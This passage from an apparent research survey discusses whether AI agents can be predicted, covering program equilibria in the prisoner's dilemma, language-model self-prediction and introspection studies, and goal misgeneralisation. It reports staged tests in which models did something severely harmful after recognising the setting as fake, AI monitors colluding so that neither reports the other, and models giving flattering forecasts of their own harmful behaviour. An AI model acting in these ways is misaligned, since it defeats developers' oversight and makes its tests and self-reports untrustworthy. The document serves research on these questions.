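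Anthropic later staged a similar exercise in which everything really was simulated. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did it only after correctly stating that the setting was fake, so it is hard to infer from these figures what they would do to real systems. Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the problem, because many training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure will usually be right to guess that it is in one. A staged test is most informative when the model can't tell that it is staged, or would act the same way if it could.

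### Programs that read each other

If two programs can read each other's code, each can base its action on what the other will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Players who can't respond to each other both defect and get 0 points.

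In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then get 2 points. A player who switched to a different program would get at most 0, because the other player's program would defect, so neither can gain by switching. Tennenholtz called such a stable pair a program equilibrium.

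Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, relay the criticism that this test is too fragile for practical use. Two programs that always act alike would defect against each other if one had an extra blank line.

A program could run its opponent and copy whatever it does. But if the opponent works the same way, each run starts another run inside it and neither program ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution in 2019. In, say, 5% of cases, the program cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise, it runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of runs ends after 20 steps on average, and both cooperate. But an opponent that always defects can exploit the program 5% of the time.

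Critch and colleagues study programs that search for proofs. One of them, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), checks every possible proof up to a certain length. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect against it.

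### Why two DupocBots cooperate

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to leave neither able to go first. Setting that limit aside for now, we can use C for the claim that both programs cooperate.

1. If there is a proof of C, both programs will find it and cooperate. Anyone who reads the code can therefore prove that if C has a proof, C is true, without knowing whether C has one.
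2. Logicians know how to construct sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then C is true."
3. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical calculation, so one can also prove that L has a proof. Together with L itself, this gives a proof of C.
4. By step 1, C is then true.
5. Steps 3 and 4 have proved that if L has a proof, C is true. This is the sentence L, so L now has a proof.
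6. Since L is proved and has a proof, C follows. The whole argument is therefore a proof of C.
7. Both programs find it and cooperate.

Steps 2 to 6 are the usual proof of Löb's theorem. In the five-and-ten problem, this theorem turned "if P has a proof, then P is true" into a proof of P. In 2019, Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, and Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check that two DupocBots cooperate.

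In the five-and-ten problem, too, a proof was correct because a program acted on it, but there the program acted against its own interests. The outcome depends on what a program tries to prove. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more trusting than DupocBot, because the argument above works just as well with "defect" in place of "cooperate".

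Duclaux and colleagues were the first to prove that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates, because CupodBot would then be exploiting it.

The table shows how many points the program on the left gets against each opponent when the limit on proof length is high enough.

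| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CupodBot | DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| DupocBot | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The limit on proof length matters even in easy cases. Critch and colleagues note that a CupodBot with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because any proof that the program will defect is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects.

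### How much do they need to know?

Few AI systems can read each other's code. An agent may be able to question another company's model but not see its weights, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues therefore gave each of eight programs only the probabilities that it was facing each of the eight. They measured transparency on a scale from 0, where the probabilities reveal nothing about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly. They also varied the programs' caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperated only if there was at least an 80% probability that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full transparency.

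At that level of caution, programs defected in every equilibrium when transparency was 0.47, but an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared at 0.48. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common. Every population with transparency at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation, and none below it did. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 if the information was about the programs' behaviour and 0.07 if it was about the text of their code. At a caution of 1, full cooperation required full transparency.

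Such sharp thresholds may be peculiar to this set of eight small programs. They also depend on an assumption about how long it takes to prove that a search for a proof will fail, which is an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem that holds whichever programs are in the set. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but acts differently, information about the programs makes no difference, and the stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is again mutual defection. So to make a difference, the information has to be about what the program will do in this particular game. Testing a program on a known set of inputs doesn't provide this information if its owner can change how it responds to all other inputs.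 Duclaux and colleagues compare this with AI models that recognise when they are being tested.

### Language models in the same games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what programs will do by reading them. They collected 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. The models were less accurate on programs that make random moves.

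The researchers then had Kimi K2 write programs for both players and rewrite them nine times, each time after seeing the opponent's previous version. They told some players only to maximise their points, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive players tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not score much higher than them. In simulated populations playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over. In a second game, which involved collecting coins on a grid, the players told only to maximise their points displaced both.

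This is weak evidence that language models will reach program equilibria on their own. The programs used their opponents' code most in the first version and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and so can be played without seeing any code. The models are also well behind today's best AI systems at programming, and those systems might be better at both hiding tricks in code and finding them.

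### When it pays to be predictable

To anyone who can read the code, DupocBot is as predictable as the program that always cooperates. But an opponent that always defects gets 3 points against the unconditional cooperator and none against DupocBot. The unconditional cooperator does the same thing whatever its opponent does, so a selfish opponent who foresees this has no reason to cooperate. An opponent who foresees how DupocBot will respond does best by cooperating. DupocBot benefits from being predictable, because if its code were unreadable, another DupocBot would find no proof that it would cooperate and would defect. The man with a secret also benefits if blackmailers can foresee that he won't pay.

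Being predictable is a disadvantage when one side can win only what the other loses. Someone who always opens with rock in rock, paper, scissors will lose that round to anyone who knows this. No conditional policy can give the opponent a reason to help in such games. Software is especially vulnerable because an attacker with a copy of a model can test thousands of messages on it in private and send the original only the one that worked.

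What benefits an AI agent can also harm its developer. Some safety methods rely on one AI system to report another's misconduct. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both would be better off if neither did, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating then means that neither reports the other, which Duclaux and colleagues call collusion. Systems could collude more easily if they could read each other. Developers therefore have good reason to make AI systems predictable to the people overseeing them, but to limit what the systems can learn about one another.

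## Do AI models predict themselves better than others can?

Developers can read an AI agent's code, run copies of it and test it in staged settings, but the agent might still have a kind of self-knowledge that they lack. People seem to know what they are about to do in a way that nobody else does. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that we know what we are intentionally doing without having to observe ourselves, and some philosophers treat this knowledge as a mark of an agent. If a language model has nothing like it, the model is in the same position as its observers when it predicts its own behaviour. A supporter of the objection from predictability could then say that the model is only another observer of a mechanism.

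Researchers test whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an otherwise equally informed outside predictor lacks. They exclude predictors who can run a copy of the model, because the copy would produce the answer itself. The outside predictors can study the model's past behaviour or read the questions it will face, but they have to forecast what it will do.

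### Training a model to predict itself

Most later work responds to an experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter of their reply if asked to continue a list of animals, whether their next number in a sequence would be even, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave them the original prompts separately and compared the answers with the predictions.

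Before being trained on facts about their own behaviour, models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained Meta's Llama 70B on facts about its own behaviour and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On types of task that neither had seen in training, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability doesn't explain the gap. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Training GPT-4o on more facts about Llama stopped improving its predictions of Llama at about 35% accuracy.

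Llama also gave fairly accurate odds for its own answers. If a model answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated forecast would give "a" a probability of 70%. In a test of this kind, Llama's forecasts missed the true frequencies by an average of 23 points before training and 8.7 points after. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama could not have learned the odds from them directly.

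Llama may simply have memorised a better record of itself. To test this, the researchers took a GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o, but it changed how GPT-4o answered ordinary questions. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%.

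Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it may internally work out "Fuji" and then report the "u". If so, it predicts itself much as a developer could predict it by running a copy. This would also explain why the trained models could not beat simple guessing when predicting the tone of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character, since a model cannot compose a whole story internally before producing its first word. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or a user's doubts would sway Llama's answers. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

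### Self-knowledge or family resemblance?

A woman might guess what her twin will order by asking herself what she would like. She would do worse with a stranger, but that wouldn't show that she has special access to her twin's mind. Similarly, a model might predict itself better than a very different model can merely because the predictor and the target are alike.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test to distinguish self-knowledge from similarity between models. They took pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and calculated which sentence each of 21 open models gave a higher probability. They then asked the models which sentence was better English. If a model has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match another model's probabilities,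 however similar the two models are. Some pairs of models were almost identical because their developers had trained them in the same way from different random starting points.

A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of very similar models. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result.

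The two results are compatible, because these models had not been trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge in models without this training. But Song and colleagues point out that *Looking Inward* did not control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o is at most distantly related to Llama, and a model nearly identical to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama did.

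Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) count their results in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* as evidence for privileged access. They trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are patterns in its internal activity that respond to particular content, such as the names of cities. When Llama-3.1-8B described its own features, a judge gave its descriptions an average of 76 out of 100. Qwen3-8B, from a different family, averaged 70. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B averaged 64, or 74 when the researchers first trained a step to translate the smaller model's activity into a form closer to its own. But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier version and a version trained to follow instructions, both averaged 77, so they described its features about as well as it did.

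*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for models without special training. On tasks such as predicting the fifth word of a reply, models generally predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). However, the other models had not learned from the behaviour of the model they were predicting, and the researchers did not control for similarity between models.

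Naphade and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 moral dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the choices it made when it had to decide immediately. Based on measurements of another model, Qwen3-32B, Naphade and colleagues suspect that asking for a prediction makes a model attend to more of the dilemma. If so, GPT-5.2 may have predicted well by solving the dilemmas more carefully, without using any information about itself, such as how reasoning would change its mind.

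A model also seems to lack some basic facts about how it is running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, cites an experiment in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models.

### From single answers to habits

Knowing how often a model will lie, cheat or give in to pressure is more useful to a developer than knowing the second letter of its reply. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested forecasts of such behaviour on nine sets of behavioural tests. They used 12 model configurations from six laboratories: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

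In one set of tests, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed, for each school or university subject. They then asked the model how often it would do this and checked whether its forecasts were higher for the subjects where it gave way more often. Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every subject. The next table gives the average correlations between forecasts and behaviour across the nine sets of tests.

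| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, with the model asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The same description, with the model asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own past results, which the model reads | 0.19 |
| The same results, which a separate analyst model reads | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, with the model asked about itself | 0.24 |
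| The exact test questions, with the model asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, with other models asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but telling the model that the question was about itself did not. In one comparison, a model's forecasts when given the exact questions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them, but hardly any knowledge of their own peculiarities. The larger models did not have detectably more of this self-knowledge.

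The last row of the table is a demanding comparison because it uses real measurements on the same tests. But it reveals little about self-knowledge when all models behave alike. In tests of academic knowledge, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so even excellent self-knowledge could have improved predictions only slightly. In tests of whether agents break rules while handling customers' requests, the share was about 97%. On one of these tests, the average of the other models was useless as a predictor, with a correlation of −0.09. Self-knowledge would have been valuable here, but the models' own forecasts reached a correlation of only 0.11. However, the models had seen only the start of each task, and long interactions are hard for anyone to forecast.

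After Blandfort and Pawar allowed for what other models do, forecasts from the exact questions still correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.12. This small correlation could reflect a little self-knowledge, but it could also arise if the model read the questions more carefully than the others did.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. When the behaviour was harmful, models predicted a rate for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would never do something is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

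### Could the input explain it?

Some researchers have looked for privileged access more directly, by asking models about their internal activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined two such experiments. In one, the original researchers measured a model's activity as it read short sentences about everyday conduct, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". They sorted the sentences into two groups by that activity, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. The model did much better than chance, apparently by accessing its own activity.

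Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier to assign the same labels. It received only the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them, so it had no access to the model's activity, yet it matched or beat the model. The labels reflected obvious properties of the sentences that anyone could have noticed. When the researchers used labels that still depended on the activity but were unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

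The other experiment is harder to explain this way. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a model's activity while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it did, and that the thought seemed to be about loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything from which it could have inferred this. With the most favourable method of injection, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

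Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's internal activity alone and only told it, in the prompt, that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which could detect real injections to some extent, often reported injections in these trials too. They did no better when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers, so they may have noticed only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

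They also set a higher standard for introspection than privileged access. The model must have an internal representation of its own state, not just a state that affects what it says. A program could print "someone has altered my activity" whenever a number passed a threshold, and it would be right every time without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. Llama's success at predicting the second letter of its replies doesn't meet this standard either, because simulating an answer is different from having a thought about one's own thinking. This distinction matters for theories of the mind, but it doesn't affect whether Llama or GPT-4o predicts Llama better.

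### What would change the model's answer?

Two other studies, both from 2026, tested whether models know what their answers depend on, and they seem to disagree.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected odd behaviour from ordinary use and looked for its causes by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a small piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two values "max" and "min" but did not use them as the ends of a range. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. A forecaster can therefore read the original exchange and predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour.

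Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 such questions each. One copy of each model learned about its own behaviour and another copy learned about the other model's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the exchanges, without training on either model, did about as well as any of them.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanations help someone else to predict it. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another model, the predictor, then guesses what the first model will conclude about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

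gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the explanation eliminates 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. This reduced the gains by between 1.7 percentage points, for the Gemma 3 models, and 4.3 points, for the GPT-5 models. So a model's explanation contains something specific to that model. But the substitute explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers and had not studied the model being predicted, so the comparison does not show that a model explains itself better than a well-informed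 outsider would.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer who noticed that the women survived both times would have had a better idea of what GPT-5.2 was trying to achieve than one who relied on its explanation.

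### What each test measures

Part of the conflict comes from different choices of outsider, and part from what the model has to forecast.

| Study | What the model forecasts or explains | Outsider | Does the model do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A feature of one short answer | An unrelated model trained on the same facts | Yes, by 17 points for Llama |
| Song and colleagues | Its preferences between sentences or words | A near-twin | No |
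| Li and colleagues | What its internal features respond to | Relatives and unrelated models | Only better than unrelated models |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it behaves in a certain way | The same model, asked about AI agents in general | No |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit would change its behaviour | Another model trained on the same facts | No |
| Mayne and colleagues | Its reasons for an answer | A model that gave the same answer | Yes, by 1.7 to 4.3 points |

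Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that training helps a model predict its single answers more than its general tendencies, because a model that reads a question computes the beginning of its answer whether or not anyone asks for a forecast. Training then only has to connect that information to a report about it. But no single calculation inside the model contains the share of a thousand users it would give in to, because that share depends on how it would respond to each of them. One of their experiments supports this hypothesis. They repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on Llama-3.3-70B, and its accuracy on single answers rose from 46% to 74%, while the correlation between its reports and its general tendencies barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

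The hypothesis does not explain every result. Predicting whether an edit would change an answer also concerns a specific case, but a model would have to simulate two long replies internally and compare them. Li and colleagues did find a self-advantage in a simpler version, where the edit removes a hint from a multiple-choice question. Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models and do not know why their result differs. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that their questions were so varied that both models were still learning the target's general habits, and any private information would have helped only later.

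### Training changes what the model is predicting

If models predict their own behavior poorly, developers could train them to do it better. Blandfort and Pawar measured how four models answered families of yes-or-no questions and then trained each model on its own results. In a typical exercise, the model saw a few questions and had to estimate how many of 100 similar ones it would answer "yes". The models became better at predicting their answers to new families of questions, but the training also changed those answers.

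This happens because the same weights produce both the forecasts and the behaviour. Training that adjusts the weights to improve the forecasts can also change anything else the model does. The model has then learned a record of how an earlier version of itself behaved. On a scale where 0 means no change, Blandfort and Pawar measured a shift of 0.27 for Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B.

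They call this a fixed-point problem, and it resembles publishing a forecast to someone who will react to it. The developers need a record that is still accurate after the model has learned it. They could measure the model again, train it on the new record and repeat, but the process might not settle. Gemma changed so little that one round was nearly enough.

Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making it behave more like other models. In a test of discrimination in decisions about people, training raised the correlation between Llama's reports and its behaviour by 0.22. But forecasts of Llama's behaviour based on the average behaviour of other models, which had not received this training, also improved, by 0.13, because Llama had become more like them. Less than half of Llama's gain was therefore specific to its predictions of itself.

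In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to explain its past behaviour can sometimes teach it to explain its current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change without part of the prompt, such as a hint, and took the correct responses from its behaviour before training. They also penalised the model for drifting from its old behaviour, but it still drifted a little. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for judgements of personal stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the model drifted further and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

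Guo and colleagues suspect that the model learns to reuse the calculation behind its behaviour when it explains that behaviour. When they replaced parts of its internal activity, changes in its answers correlated with changes in its explanations at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is some of the best evidence that a model's reports about itself can depend on what drives its behaviour. But it doesn't show that an outsider trained on the same facts would do worse, and Karvonen and colleagues saw no improvement in their own test when they added a similar penalty.

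### Does an agent have to know what it will do?

If models forecast their own habits no better than well-informed outsiders do, they are in a position that people are often in too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, compares models' explanations with experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that had not caused them. In a study that Nicholas Epley and David Dunning reported in 2000, 83% of students expected to buy a flower at a coming charity sale, but they thought that only 56% of their fellow students would. In the end, 43% did. The students predicted other people more accurately than themselves, and their mistakes about themselves were flattering, like those of the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested. These mistakes are not good evidence that the students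 had no goals.

The theories and measures of goals don't require self-prediction either. The mouse that always walks to the cheese gets the highest possible score for seeking cheese, even though it makes no forecasts. We could also fit a thermostat with a light that comes on one second before the thermostat starts the boiler. The light would perfectly predict when the thermostat acts, but it wouldn't make the thermostat any more of an agent.

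A philosopher who follows Anscombe can object that these experiments test the wrong kind of knowledge. They mostly ask models about situations they are not in, and often forbid them to reason, so the models have to forecast what they would do rather than decide, as a guest does when ordering breakfast. A closer test would be whether an agent that writes "I will run the tests and then delete the old files" goes on to do so. A model might reliably do what it says it will do and still be bad at forecasting its own habits, as many people are.

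## Does a model of an AI's goals help to predict it in new situations?

Forecasts of a model's habits, whether from the model itself or from the average behaviour of other models, concern situations that researchers can set up and measure. Alignment researchers worry most about situations nobody has tested. Some are too dangerous to stage, such as giving an AI agent control of a real power grid to see whether it misuses that control. Others depend on abilities or permissions that no system has had before.

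A record of past behaviour predicts well as long as new cases resemble old ones. It can fail under distribution shift, when people use a system in situations that differ from those in which developers trained or tested it. Suppose that a purchasing agent has asked for approval before every large payment in 10,000 tests. We can confidently predict that it will ask in another such test. But if a manager could see the payment log in every test, an agent that wants to follow the company's rules and an agent that wants to avoid complaints would both have asked every time. More tests with a working log would not distinguish them, but if the log broke, the rule-follower would still ask and the other might not.

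Knowing an agent's goal seems to help predict what it will do in situations that its past behaviour doesn't cover. If Mr Jones's neighbour knew that he watered his lawn to keep it green, she could predict that he would stop watering a lawn that stayed green by itself, even if she had only ever seen him water ordinary grass. Developers can make similar predictions about an AI system only if the goal they attribute to it still describes it when circumstances change.

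### Why should a goal carry over?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought Dennett's intentional stance was a good account of what people mean by an agent, but that it could not by itself support forecasts that AI could cause human extinction. On this account, calling a system an agent means only that people can reliably predict it by ascribing goals and beliefs to it. They have checked this only in situations they have observed, none of which involved extinction. In these forecasts, a system does something new because it is pursuing the wrong goal, and Shah asked why the goal description should remain reliable in that kind of case. The same applies to reassuring forecasts, since a goal of being helpful might predict a system's behavior in every test and still fail to predict it in new situations.

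The reply was that we can require a goal description to hold in new cases as well as old ones. To have any confidence that it will, we need further assumptions about how the system works, such as its internal mechanisms or what its kind of training tends to produce. These assumptions add to the intentional stance without replacing it, because they explain why a goal description should keep working. Shah agreed, so the disagreement was small, but anyone who forecasts from a goal still needs to say what else they are assuming.

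Training often does not determine which goal an agent learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every label in its training data is right, the agent may learn to report either whether the code is correct or whether a human engineer would call it correct. Both policies fit the training data perfectly, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

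Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether knowing how an agent was trained helps to predict its choices in new situations. They trained small neural networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some networks learned one goal object, and others learned one and then another. The researchers then put 108 trained agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which they reached first, for each of 276 pairs. The agents' training hadn't specified what to do when faced with two objects, but their choices were still orderly. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often.

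The agents' choices usually depended more on an object's shape than its colour, and features they had learned to seek in the first stage of training still attracted them after the second. Assuming that an agent simply pursues the last goal it was trained on would therefore often have led to wrong predictions. Brown and Young then built a simple model of how training changes a few hidden variables, and it predicted the agents' preferences well from their training history alone. Their model supplies the kind of extra assumption that Shah's objection calls for. But the agents were tiny compared with language models, whose training has many more stages and far less clear-cut goals.

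### How far behaviour alone can take us

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates what a forecaster could not predict about an AI even under very generous assumptions. The AI has a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what. The world model is grounded, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of each decision are exactly right in the training environment. The AI always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. The forecaster knows the AI's utility function and has seen the results of every available decision in training, but she doesn't know the world model.

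The AI then faces a change that it knows about. Bellot and colleagues call the AI weakly predictable if the forecaster can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. To rule out a decision, she has to show that some alternative is better under every world model that fits the data. The preference gap is the difference in expected utility between two decisions, as the AI sees it.

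Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery depends on the treatment, on blood pressure, which is either 0 or 1, and on a hidden factor that divides patients into five equally common types. The developers now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. The table shows what happened in training and what two possible world models imply about the new patients.

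| Hidden type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training with A / B | With the drug, model 1: A / B | With the drug, model 2: A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No / yes | No / yes | No / yes |
| 2 | 0 | No / yes | No / no | Yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | Yes / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | Yes / yes | Yes / yes | Yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | No / no | No / yes | Yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

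Both models fit the training data perfectly. They agree about types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already 1, and disagree only about the other three types, whom nobody has observed with a blood pressure of 1. An AI with model 1 will choose treatment B for the new patients, and an AI with model 2 will choose A. The forecaster can't tell which model the AI has, so she can't predict its choice.

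She can still calculate how bad each treatment might look to the AI. Treatment B helps the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, and in the worst case none of the other 60%. Within the group whose blood pressure was 1, Treatment A helps patients who make up 20% of the total. In the best case it also helps all of the other 60%, for a total of 80%. The preference gap in favour of B could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of A could likewise be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. A treatment is ruled out only if the lowest possible gap in favour of its rival is above zero. Neither figure is, so the data lean towards B but don't rule out A.

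The first theorem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* generalises this calculation. Write z for the value that the change imposes, P_d(z) for how often that value occurred in training under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] for the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AI has no other information about each case, the forecaster can rule out decision d* exactly when some other decision d satisfies:

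P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] − (P_d*(z) × E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z)) > 0

The part before the minus sign is d's worst possible result, since it counts only the cases already observed. The part in brackets is the best possible result for d*, since it assumes a perfect outcome in every case not yet observed. The full theorem also covers an AI that sees further facts about each case, which adds a denominator to both parts. If the condition fails for every alternative, there are always two world models that fit the data but differ on d*.

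If the decision doesn't affect how often z occurs, as in the medical example, the left-hand side can be positive only if z occurred in more than half of the training cases. Even if d always succeeded in the observed cases and d* always failed, the left-hand side would be P(z) − (1 − P(z)). In the medical example, z occurred in 40% of cases, so no results could have ruled out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had a blood pressure of 1, and B had helped 80% of those patients and A only 30%, the left-hand side would be 0.72 − (0.27 + 0.10) = 0.35, and the forecaster could be sure that the AI would choose B.

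The paper also shows that data from several environments narrow the range, as does knowing which factors affect which others. If the forecaster and the AI know only that something about blood pressure has changed, the forecaster can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. Small departures from the assumptions weaken the bounds by a limited amount. For example, if the AI's beliefs about the training environment can be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure, the two lower bounds fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88.

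The strongest assumption is that the forecaster knows the utility function, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out. Bellot and colleagues partly relax this assumption. Suppose the AI has its own idea of a good outcome and counts at least 90% of recoveries as good. The lower bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing connects the AI's goal with recovery, both bounds are −1, the lowest possible value, and the data give no information about what the AI will do.

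These are worst cases because they allow for every world model that fits the data, however contrived. A doctor who knew the pharmacology might find model 2 absurd and confidently expect the AI to choose B. The doctor would then be making another assumption about how the AI works, which would be reasonable if the AI had learned from the same medical literature.

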